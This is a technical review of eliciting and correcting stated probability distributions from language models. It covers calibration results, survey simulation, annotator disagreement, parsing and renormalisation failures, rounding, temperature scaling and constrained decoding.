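When Qwen3-4B rated every option but wasn't asked to make the numbers total 1, its ECE on multiple-choice questions was 0.391, almost the same as the 0.393 it had with two guesses. So for this model, rating every option was better than rating two only when the numbers had to total 1. A separate test on MMLU-Pro supports this. Qwen3-4B's ECE there was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four, and 0.216 with as many guesses as the question had options, but 0.091 with the distribution prompt.

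Including a "none of the above" option mattered much more for Qwen3-4B than for GPT-4.1. A model that can produce only one answer to an open question has to give that answer a probability of 1 unless it can assign some probability to "none of the above". A fixed set of labels, like the one in the staged prompt, doesn't need this option as long as one of the labels always fits.

In three of the four rows, dividing the numbers afterwards gave a lower average ECE than asking for a total of 1. On multiple-choice questions, the whole advantage came from MedXpertQA, where the models gave similar numbers to many options and division sharply lowered the highest one. On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, both models had a lower ECE when the prompt asked for the total. Their accuracy on MMLU-Pro was also higher with that prompt, by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.8 for GPT-4.1.

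The distribution prompt might also work simply because it makes the model write more. Qwen3-4B used the most tokens with it and the fewest with the single-confidence prompt. To test this, Wang, Ma and Liu tried a longer single-confidence prompt from earlier work, which told the model to consider alternative approaches and list its uncertainties. On HotpotQA, the longer prompt cut Qwen3-4B's ECE from 0.647 to 0.455, so their conclusion that the longer instructions brought no improvement is too strong. But the distribution prompt lowered ECE further, to 0.322, and it beat the longer prompt in all eight pairings of model and open dataset.

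In a published example, a model answered a nine-option question about advertising rules. With the single-confidence prompt, it chose option I at 0.98. With the distribution prompt, it first gave option I 0.60 and the other eight options a combined 0.55. Because the total was 1.15, it then cut the five weakest options from 0.05 to 0.02 each. This correction didn't change the 0.60, so it doesn't explain why option I scored lower than before. The model apparently gave option I a lower number because it was rating the options side by side.

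### After further training

Training can remove much of the overconfidence that the prompt is meant to correct. Wang, Ma and Liu used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a reward steers it towards the better ones, and they rewarded accurate confidence as well as right answers. Training Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA reduced its ECE on other HotpotQA questions from 0.647 to 0.054 with a single confidence, and from 0.322 to 0.029 with a full distribution.

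The prompts still differed in calibration on unfamiliar material. On the diagnostic cases, which were not part of this training, the same model had an ECE of 0.454 with a single confidence and 0.156 with a full distribution. Training on medical questions gave a similar result. Average ECE on the three multiple-choice datasets was 0.318 with a single confidence, 0.261 with two guesses and 0.180 with a full distribution, at nearly equal accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B was a partial exception, because on MedQA it was both more accurate and better calibrated after training with a single confidence.

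### Mathematics

The distribution prompt failed on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results before and after reinforcement learning on 2,359 other mathematics problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence | 73.4% / 73.7% | 0.239 / 0.229 | 0.741 / 0.776 |
| Two guesses | 68.4% / 72.9% | 0.281 / 0.201 | 0.774 / 0.786 |
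| Full distribution | 67.0% / 74.0% | 0.305 / 0.205 | 0.653 / 0.775 |

Wang, Ma and Liu point out that a worked solution leads to one answer, and each step in it is usually either right or wrong. Someone who isn't sure which album a singer released first can name two or three candidates, but someone who has just solved an equation would have to invent a mistake to get a second answer. The two-guess prompt doesn't require probabilities to add up to a fixed total, yet it also lowered accuracy by 5 points, which suggests that having to produce alternatives caused most of the drop.

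The scores are also consistent with a model that put nearly all its probability on one answer. Accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident throughout, is about 0.97 for both the single confidence and the full distribution. Training brought accuracy back up, but someone using a commercial model through a prompt can't train it.

Text classification is closer to the multiple-choice questions, because the user supplies the labels. The exception could still matter for labels that depend on a calculation, such as whether an invoice adds up.

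### What carries over to the staged prompt

These experiments support only the last step of the staged prompt, the request for a full distribution, because none of the three prompts puts the label first. The models could also reason in writing before answering. In the advertising example, the model rated the options, added up its numbers and corrected them before it wrote the final JSON. A model with no hidden reasoning that may write only a dict has to get each number right the first time. If it gives the first label 0.95, the other labels have to share the remaining 0.05. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement remains under those conditions.

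### Doubt and disagreement

So far, each question has had one right answer, and the distribution has expressed the model's uncertainty about which answer is right. A distribution can also describe how a group of people would answer. Suppose 60% of readers would label an ambiguous message "sadness" and 40% would label it "love". A model with accurate estimates of these shares should give 0.6 for sadness and 0.4 for love if the user asks how readers would label the message. If the user asks which label most readers would choose, the model should give sadness a probability close to 1.

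The staged prompt fits either meaning, so the right numbers depend on where the test labels came from. If each label came from one randomly chosen reader, 0.6 and 0.4 would get the best expected Brier score, and the two meanings would coincide. If the labels came from a majority vote, the same numbers would be badly underconfident. In its review of earlier work, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) similarly distinguishes how often each answer occurs from the probability that an event holds.

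Probabilities and vote shares are easy to confuse. *QSTN* (2025) presents software for giving questionnaires to language models, with stated distributions as one of the response formats. QSTN's *Tutorial 2* recommends this format for predicting "probabilities of several different outcomes", but its example prompt asks what percentage of the vote each candidate will win in the 2024 US presidential election. Llama-3.2-3B gave Trump 40%, DeSantis 30%, Biden 25%, Kennedy 5% and Harris 0%. If these are vote shares, Trump leads by 10 points, and his chance of winning would be much higher than 40%.

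### Simulating surveys

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents want the spread of answers. They usually score it by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's distribution $p$ and the human one $h$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - h_k|$$

It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

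*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways to get a distribution from a model: asking it for percentages, asking it for a sequence of 30 simulated answers written as letters, as in "ABBBA", and reading the token probabilities of the answer letters. The questions covered political views in the United States, values in different countries, and interest in books. The table gives the average distance from the real answers of the group in question, such as Democrats or women.

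| Model | Stated | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Stated distributions were the closest to the true distribution for every model. Raw token probabilities did worse than giving all answers the same probability, which scored 0.363. Their main problem was putting nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Temperature scaling fixed most of this for the two OpenAI models, and made GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probabilities about as good as its stated distributions. The simulated answers were at some disadvantage, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would have missed it by 0.115 on average.

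Meister and colleagues also ran a test that required no knowledge of people. They told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds it was given. When it instead wrote out the distribution or a sequence of flips, the results were much closer to those odds. A model can therefore describe a distribution that its token probabilities don't match.

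Later studies have mostly agreed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted stated distributions because of these results. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared them with repeated sampling on nine tasks and found stated distributions more accurate for most general-purpose models, but models built to predict human behaviour tended to do better with sampling. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated the distribution.

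In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) simulated individual people and then combined their answers into group totals. They compared eight methods on ten open models and four political surveys, with 32 million simulated answers. For group totals, stated distributions came closest to the real survey on three of the four surveys. On the fourth, about the 2025 German election, three other methods did slightly better.

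For predicting what a particular person would answer, asking for a single choice did a little better than asking for a distribution on all four surveys. Single choices were also more stable. When Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, the larger models agreed with themselves more often if they had to pick one answer than if they stated a distribution. (On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.74 and 0.60.)

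### A good shape and a different answer

A stated distribution can match a group's answers well even when its most probable answer isn't the one the model would choose. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as members of different national groups. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated probability differed from the one with the highest token probability, which is the answer the model gives at a sampling temperature of 0.

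When Liu and colleagues compared each method's most probable answer with the most common human answer, stated distributions and token probabilities scored about the same. The stated distributions were better because they were fairly flat, like human opinion, while the token probabilities were concentrated on one answer.

A model can also score well by spreading its probabilities evenly. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely OLMo-3.1-32B's stated distributions matched opinion there, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia was spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that knew nothing about the country could score well with a flat guess. Flat guesses can't fully explain the earlier results, because the stated distributions that Meister and colleagues collected were much closer to the human ones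 than a uniform guess was.

Liu and colleagues suggest mixing the two distributions with a weight $w$:

$$p = w\,p_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{stated}}$$

They chose the weight so that the model's actual answer usually remained the most probable one in the mixture. Averaged over six models and three datasets, the share of questions on which the favourites agreed rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from human opinion also grew, from 0.288 to 0.338. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with Claude.

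### When annotators disagree

Disagreement among the people who label training and test data is closer to the staged prompt's task. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) estimated models' distributions from token probabilities and from repeated sampling. Neither method captured how people disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another. They didn't ask the models to state a distribution.

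*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a language model to estimate how annotators would split. The datasets covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, all reduced to yes-or-no labels. In one method, the model stated what share of annotators would say yes. In the other, it gave the most likely label ten times, and the share of yes answers was the estimate. The comparison covered 120 combinations of model size, type of reasoning, dataset and prompt.

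| Measure | Combinations in which the stated share did better |
|---|---|
| Finding the items on which people disagree | 95.0% |
| Distance from the true share, ordinary items | 92.5% |
| Distance from the true share, items with high disagreement | 98.3% |
| Predicting the majority label | 28.3% |

The stated share was better at almost everything except predicting the label. Wang, Ma and Liu, in contrast, found that asking for a distribution barely changed accuracy. But Ni and colleagues asked about a whole group of annotators in one condition and about the likeliest label in the other, and the sampled label had the benefit of ten attempts. Someone who needs both the majority label and the amount of disagreement may do best to ask for them separately.

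Ordinary chat models estimated disagreement better when they wrote out their reasoning. But on items with high disagreement, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues had suspected that such training, which rewards a single correct answer, might not suit questions with several valid ones.

### Ranges of probability

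A full distribution doesn't show how well supported its probabilities are. A model may give sadness and love 0.5 each because there is good evidence that they are equally likely, or because there is too little evidence to tell. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) propose asking for a range instead. For each answer, they prompt the model for a lower probability, the smallest it considers plausible, and an upper probability, the largest it considers defensible.

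The lower probabilities must add up to no more than 1 and the upper ones to no less than 1, since otherwise no distribution would fit inside the ranges. With $\underline{p}_k$ for the lower probability of answer $k$, the imprecision of the whole reply is at most

$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \underline{p}_k$$

If a model is certain of an even split, both ranges run from 0.5 to 0.5 and the imprecision is 0. The ranges might run from 0.1 to 0.9 if the model has no information about the outcome, which gives an imprecision of 0.8.

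Yang, Muandet and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5-mini with puzzles that let them control both kinds of uncertainty. The model had to work out a rule for scrambling letters from examples. Random changes to the letters' case made several outputs acceptable, creating uncertainty that more knowledge could not remove, while extra examples made the rule easier to learn. The ranges stayed about the same width when the random changes increased, but narrowed roughly in line with the model's errors when the model saw more examples. An ordinary stated confidence stayed too low even after the model had learned the rule.

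The benefit was smaller on real questions. On three sets of questions with one right answer, GPT-5 had an average AUROC of 0.797 with a single confidence, 0.802 with four guesses and 0.801 with ranges. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 0.697, 0.713 and 0.743. Each set had only 200 questions. The comparison also didn't include a full distribution, so we can't tell from it whether ranges would work better than a full distribution.

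With a range, the user also has to choose which end to act on. A helpline that wants to see any message with at least a 0.05 chance of fear could apply that threshold to the upper probability and read more messages, or to the lower probability and miss more. Yang, Muandet and colleagues compared the ranges with the answers the model picked on ambiguous questions, and found that it most often picked the answer with the highest lower probability.

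## When the returned numbers do not form a usable distribution

The user's software has to find the dict in the reply to the staged prompt, match its names to the labels and check the total of the probabilities. Often it also corrects them with a formula. A reply can fail at any of these steps. The software can usually repair it, but every repair assumes something about the missing or faulty numbers.

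### Replies the software cannot read

Some replies contain no dict because the model refused or answered in prose, and others have extra text around the dict. Both are easy to detect because Python reports an error when it tries to read them. A more tolerant parser can look for a dict inside the text, but it needs a rule for replies with more than one, because models sometimes draft an answer and repeat it at the end. *Hearsay or Fact?* takes the last one. It changed its rule after checking the kinds of format failure but before anyone looked at the probabilities, so the change couldn't favour a particular result.

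A parser can also extract the wrong number without raising an error. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for single probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes gave its answer first and then an explanation containing other numbers between 0 and 1. When Potash parsed all the replies again with one improved rule, 125 of Haiku's 1,890 extracted answers changed, along with four of GLM 5.3's. None changed for the other five models.

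Strict parsers can favour certain kinds of reply. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B listed travel destinations with probabilities for 20 imaginary people. A strict parser could read 3 of the 20 replies, and a more tolerant one read all 20. The first three had yielded an average of 13 destinations, while the full set averaged 23.9. Some long replies had run into the output limit and broken off in the middle, so short ones were more likely to survive. (The tolerant parser may also have found more destinations in the same three replies.)

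Current large models rarely produce unreadable replies. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports results from 25,920 requests to six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only 22 replies were still missing after one retry. In a later experiment, 2,556 of 2,560 replies were readable on the first attempt. Most of these requests were for one number or a few estimates, which are easier to format than a distribution over 60 labels.

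### Rerunning and dropping

Wang and colleagues resent the prompt when a reply was unusable and dropped the item if that failed. If an evaluator drops a share $d$ of the items, the reported accuracy differs from the accuracy on all items by

$$d\,(a_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{dropped}})$$

If an evaluator drops 5% of the items, and the model is right on 80% of the rest and 50% of the dropped ones, the reported accuracy of 80% is 1.5 percentage points too high. The evaluator can't know the accuracy on the dropped items without readable replies, but can calculate the lowest and highest possible overall accuracy by counting every dropped item as wrong and then as right.

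Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked models how particular people would answer survey questions. On the World Values Survey, 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's distributions were invalid, and it was 18.2% accurate on the 440 valid ones. Its accuracy on all the requests could therefore be anywhere from about 3%, if every invalid answer counts as wrong, to 88%, if every one counts as right.

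Their results also show how typical the surviving items were. As a baseline, they used a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with similar demographics, and scored it on the same items as each model. The table was right 38.8% of the time on the full set and 40.4% on the items for which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a valid distribution, so those items were slightly easier. An evaluator can run the same check with any simple classifier that produces an answer for every item.

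Rerunning also introduces bias. Suppose a model usually adds an explanation when a message is ambiguous and otherwise writes a bare dict. At a sampling temperature of 1, some replies to the ambiguous message will still be bare dicts, and these are likely to be the more confident replies. Repeating the request until the software can read the reply therefore selects for confidence. At a temperature of 0, a retry rarely helps unless the evaluator changes the wording, and then the difficult items get a different prompt from the rest.

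Evaluators also differ in how they count failures. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), in which models judge whether formal mathematics matches its intended meaning, leaves failures out of precision and recall but counts them as wrong when computing accuracy. If a model gives 90 readable replies to 100 items and 81 are right, its accuracy is 81% under this rule and 90% if the failures are dropped.

### Missing and invented labels

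A readable dict may still contain the wrong names. The software should check them against the list of labels, because a lookup may fail without raising an error. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) describes replies that used the name "datamodellename" instead of "datamodelname". They were valid JSON, but the software looked for the correct name, found nothing and recorded an empty answer. Other replies contained categories that didn't exist. Constraining decoding to valid JSON doesn't by itself prevent either error.

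Duplicate names can also go unnoticed. If a dict lists sadness twice, Python keeps the second value and discards the first without a warning. *LeanReviewBench* rejects replies with duplicate names.

Missing labels are common when the list is long. The example that Wang and colleagues print for the request about the speakers has only three of the 60 intents, although they may have shortened it for the page. Those three add up to 1, so the other 57 can only be 0. The repair is less obvious when the listed values add up to less than 1. Suppose the reply to the sad message gives sadness 0.8, joy 0.05 and love 0.05, and leaves out the other three emotions. The software could give the missing labels 0 and divide the listed values by their total of 0.9, which raises sadness to 0.89. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's parser uses this method. The software could also keep the listed values and split the remaining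 0.1 among the missing labels. The first repair makes sense if the model left out labels because their probability was 0, and the second if it stopped before finishing the list.

If the model returns a label that isn't on the list, the software can safely correct a misspelling such as "sadnes". Moving the probability of "regret" to "sadness" is a judgement about meaning, and someone else might move it to "fear". Deleting "regret" and rescaling the rest assumes that its probability belongs to the other labels in proportion to their existing probabilities.

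### Sums other than 1

Stated probabilities for a full set of labels are inconsistent if they don't add up to 1. Suppose someone treats six stated probabilities as fair prices for six tickets, each of which pays 1 if its label is right. If the probabilities add up to 1.10, buying all six tickets costs 1.10 and pays exactly 1, a certain loss of 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses this idea to test whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

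Wang and colleagues counted how often each model's distribution summed to 1. For both Claude models, it did so more than 95% of the time on IMDB and Emotion and less often on Massive, which has 60 labels. At a sampling temperature of 1, the rate on Massive tended to fall further, particularly for Claude 2. Mixtral's rates were 75.5% on IMDB, 73.8% on Emotion and 57.8% on Massive. Its low rate on IMDB is surprising because the film reviews have only two labels, so the second probability is 1 minus the first. However, its average total on IMDB was close to 1 with little variation, so most of the errors must have been small.

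Their formula counts a success only if the total equals 1, and they don't mention a tolerance. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so this rule can reject a correct reply. For example, adding the numbers in the paper's emotion example from left to right (0.8, four times 0.05, and 0) gives 1.0000000000000002 in standard computer arithmetic. Such errors are rare with two numbers, so they are unlikely to explain Mixtral's result on IMDB. They could have lowered the success rates on the other datasets if the software required exact equality.

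*Jev-ToM* (2026) tests Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing them as text. In 448 of 9,522 responses (4.7%), the probabilities added up to about 0.01 more or less than 1. For example, one response gave 0.94 to one option, 0.05 to another and 0 to the rest. Raising the tolerance to 0.001 made no difference, but most of these responses passed at a tolerance of 0.01. These errors probably come from rounding to two decimals, just as three equal probabilities round to 0.33 each and add up to 0.99.

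With current language models, the probabilities usually add up to nearly 1. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for distributions over the categories in three collections of social-science texts. They required totals to be within one in a million of 1 and corrected none of the replies, yet had to exclude very few. Potash asked for the probability of each possibility in a separate call, so no model could see its other answers. The total's median distance from 1 was still at most 0.02 for each of the seven models, though most of those totals were sums of only two or three probabilities.

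The standard repair is to divide every probability by the total instead of asking the model to do it. This assumes that every probability is too high or too low by the same factor. Even a small correction can change a decision. If the six probabilities add up to 1.10 and fear is at 0.05, division lowers fear to about 0.045, and a helpline that only sees messages with fear at 0.05 or above will miss this one.

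Dividing by the total works less well on numbers from separate questions. In *Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (Li, He and Li, 2026), Jev judged whether each of three labels applied to a text, one label at a time. Exactly one label applied to each text, but the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. They differed by an average of 0.091 from the probabilities Jev gave when it saw all three options together. After division the difference was 0.096, so the two sets of probabilities differed in more than scale.

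Dividing by the total also hides faults from later steps. The reply {'probability': 0.99} has a positive total, so software that checks only the total would turn it into a probability of 1 for a label that doesn't exist. *Hearsay or Fact?* accepts any positive total but separately reports how many totals fall between 0.95 and 1.05, so readers can see how much correction the results needed.

### Exact zeros

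A stated 0 is hard to interpret. The model may have rounded down a small probability, filled in the end of a long list, or treated the label as impossible. The distribution still adds up to 1, so the software has to check for zeros separately. The most useful check is to count how often the true label received a 0 on items with known labels.

That count can also be used to replace the zeros. If the true label had a stated probability of 0 in 2% of the items, the labels given 0 should together get about 2%. Split evenly over 58 labels, that is roughly 0.0003 each, and the other probabilities must then be reduced so that the total is 1. This assumes that all the zero labels are about equally likely, which is doubtful for a request about loudspeakers, where another volume intent is far more plausible than a taxi intent.

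The choice of replacement can affect comparisons between models. Potash moved every probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 to the nearer limit, which affected 6.6% to 9.6% of each model's answers, and found that the conclusions didn't depend on the limits. The limits mattered more when Li, He and Li compared the consistency of Jev with that of token probabilities from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale that gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. The gap between the two fell from 1.74 to 1.24 when they moved the limits from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.05 and 0.95.

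### Rounded numbers

Models tend to write round numbers. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Newer models do this too. When Li, He and Li asked Qwen3.8-27B for stated probabilities in September 2026, its 960 answers included only eight different values, and 70.1% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. To detect this, the evaluator can count the distinct values and calculate the share of answers that use the most common ones.

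A model that states only a few distinct confidence values gives users few thresholds for rejecting answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used eight values, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the answers left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a user who required 98% would have to send an extra 16% of the sentences to a person.

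This example makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. The percentages imply 14 errors among about 665 answers at the first threshold, so one fewer error would have raised accuracy above 98%. The next 140 answers to be rejected all had the same confidence and contained about 7 errors. If the user had rejected 24 of them at random, the expected accuracy on the remaining answers would have been 98%, with a rejection rate of about 26%. Choosing randomly among ties is a legitimate way to meet a target, though it would be hard to defend to someone whose case it affected.

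Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy is to weight each possible digit by its token probability. If the model writes "95" but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the tens contribute 87 instead of 90. If the second digit had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, the units contribute 4 instead of 5, for a confidence of 91. This increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630 and reached 98% accuracy with 28.1% of answers rejected. The calculation treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true, and it needs a service that returns token probabilities.

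Rounding can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often summarise a method by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. When confidences take only a few values, the curve has few thresholds, and its area depends on how researchers join the points. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways to get a confidence. Using the share of four sampled answers that agreed ranked best when they joined the points with straight lines and worst when they used steps. Part of the reason is a convention that sets accuracy to 100% when every answer is rejected. A straight line from the last real threshold up to that point adds area for accuracy that no user could obtain.

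Asking for more decimal places is the simplest remedy. Wang and colleagues found that, without further instructions, models mostly chose among the eleven values from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They then asked Claude 3 for two decimal places on IMDB. The table gives the results for the corrected probabilities.

| Measure | One decimal | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| ECE (percentage points) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
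| Largest gap in any one bin (percentage points) | 52.5 | 10.2 |
| Log loss | 0.184 | 0.187 |

The second decimal gave the user a finer choice of thresholds, but average calibration got slightly worse. The large gap with one decimal may come from a bin with very few reviews, so the smaller gap with two decimals is weak evidence of an improvement. Wang and colleagues still call two decimals beneficial, which is reasonable for a user who needs to set thresholds. Sun and colleagues' test of three decimals showed that more digits don't always help.

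Asking for a second decimal also reversed some answers. For more than 95% of the reviews, the two probabilities differed by less than 0.2, but Wang and colleagues found two reviews whose probability of being positive fell from 0.9 to 0.15. The new answer was wrong for one, which praised *Boogie Nights*, and right for the other, which mocked a film's special effects.

### Disagreement between separate requests

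Because of such reversals, the label a model gives when asked for a label alone may not be the one with the highest probability in its distribution. An evaluator can detect this only by requesting both the label and the distribution on a sample of items. Requesting the label twice, in slightly different words, shows how much disagreement to expect from wording alone. *Jev-ToM* found three cases in which, even within a single response, the option Jev selected wasn't the one with the highest probability.

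Ties are a less visible source of disagreement. If sadness and love both have 0.4, most software picks whichever label comes first in the dict. Rounding makes ties more common.

Wang and Li avoided the problem by taking each label from the distribution instead of requesting it separately. This assumes that the distribution identifies the best label, but Ni and colleagues found that requesting the label directly predicted the majority label better. The distribution can still be useful when its top label is wrong. Wang and Li estimated statistical relationships, such as how hate speech differs between platforms, from either the labels or the full distributions, then corrected the estimates with a few hundred human labels. The distributions gave smaller errors than the labels in all nine pairings of model and dataset after this correction, but in only five without it.

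A distribution can pass every check so far and still conflict with the model's answers to related questions. Li, He and Li asked Qwen3.8-27B for the probability that a label applied and, separately, for the probability that it didn't. The two should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.122 on average. Most sums were close to 1, but in 47 of 480 pairs the model gave both statements a probability above 0.5.

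Potash tested a more demanding relation. A model read reports about whether a textile plant would close, some from a newspaper that might be careful or careless. The probability of closure has to equal the average of its probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Here 0.258 is the chance that the newspaper is careful. The models gave all these probabilities in separate calls. On problems of this kind, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the answer implied by its other probabilities by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. These mostly went in different directions on different problems, so no single correction would remove them. A user can still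 treat them as a warning sign, because they can be found without knowing the right answer. Depending on the model, answers with large inconsistencies had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of consistent ones. Part of that link is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

### Correcting the probabilities

Once the distribution is complete, the user can try to correct overconfidence or underconfidence with temperature scaling. The method comes from ordinary classifiers, which compute a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ first:

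$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the distribution flatter, and one below 1 makes it sharper. The user picks the value that works best on items with known labels.

A language model's reply contains probabilities and no logits. Putting the probabilities straight into the formula applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities, and this flattens them severely. With two labels at 0.99 and 0.01 and a temperature of 1, the first becomes

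$$\frac{e^{0.99}}{e^{0.99} + e^{0.01}} \approx 0.73$$

Wang and colleagues prove that with $K$ labels, the result can never exceed $e/(K-1+e)$, even if the model was certain. That limit is 0.73 for two labels, 0.35 for six and 0.04 for 60.

They therefore take the logarithm of each probability first and use it as the logit. The formula then becomes

$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

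The correction also makes the numbers sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, it only divides each number by the total. For Claude 2 on IMDB, the best temperature was 1.12, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.984. The logarithms of 0.99 and 0.01 differ by 4.595, and dividing by 1.12 reduces that difference to 4.103.

Zero has no finite logarithm, so Wang and colleagues' code adds one billionth to every probability before taking logarithms. This lets the program run, but it still treats a label given zero probability as almost impossible. If that label is correct, it adds about 20.7 to the total log loss, as much as roughly 2,000 correct labels given a probability of 0.99.

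A temperature below 1 increases the penalty for such a zero. On Emotion, the best temperature for Claude 3 was 0.83, which raises the penalty from 20.7 to about 25. This probably explains why, in the paper, the correction raised Claude 3's log loss there from 2.11 to 2.30 even though it halved the ECE from 7.8 to 3.9 percentage points.

The correction lowered ECE for all nine pairings of model and dataset at a sampling temperature of 0. ECE fell most for Mixtral on Emotion, from 16.9 to 4.9 points. Wang and colleagues also fitted a temperature to the probabilities directly, without taking the logarithm first. That temperature was much lower, which undid most of the flattening. The next table shows how the methods change a stated probability when there are two labels, using the temperatures fitted for Claude 2 on IMDB.

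| Stated probability | Softmax, temperature 1 | Softmax, temperature 0.30 | Logarithm first, temperature 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

On the items that all three models answered, direct scaling gave a lower ECE than the logarithm method in five of the nine pairings and a lower log loss in all nine. For Claude 3 on Massive, ECE was 2.2 points with direct scaling and 7.3 with logarithms, but for Mixtral on Emotion it was 8.8 with direct scaling and 5.0 with logarithms.

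Wang and colleagues argue that direct scaling is incorrect because it yields temperatures below 1 even for overconfident models, when a value below 1 should mean underconfidence. This is a good reason not to interpret the fitted temperature as a measure of overconfidence, but it doesn't give us reason to expect worse probabilities from direct scaling.

The zeros probably explain the difference in log loss. Direct scaling never gives a label a probability close to 0. With 60 labels and the temperature fitted for Claude 3 on Massive, its largest possible loss on one item is about 6.4, while the logarithm method's loss is about 13 when the true label gets a zero. Replacing zeros with a value larger than one billionth might therefore remove much of direct scaling's advantage, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

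## What format instructions do to accuracy

The last three lines of the staged prompt require the model to write only the full distribution as a Python dict, with no other words or explanation. This lets a program read the reply and stops the model from reasoning in it. A required format alone can also unintentionally limit reasoning before the answer, because a model that has to fill in fields often writes less reasoning or writes it after the answer. Studies of how much a format lowers accuracy don't always separate the effect of the format itself from the effect of limiting reasoning.

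### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A format instruction is a sentence in the prompt, and the model can ignore it. Constrained decoding works on the token probabilities instead. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to 0 and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[v \text{ is valid}]}$$

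Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the token can continue a valid reply and 0 if it can't. At any one step, the mask doesn't change the odds between two permitted tokens. If 8 is twice as likely as 7 for the first decimal before masking, it is still twice as likely afterward.

When labels span several tokens, the mask can distort their probabilities because it is applied one token at a time. Suppose a model would label a message "loneliness" with probability 0.54, "fear" with 0.40 and "love" with 0.06, but only "fear" and "love" are on the list. If "loneliness" and "love" both start with the token "lo", that token has a probability of 0.60, and the mask permits it because "love" is a valid label. The only permitted continuation is then "ve", so the model writes "love" 60% of the time. If the model wrote freely and invalid labels were discarded, "love" would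 make up 13% of the remaining answers (0.06 out of 0.46).

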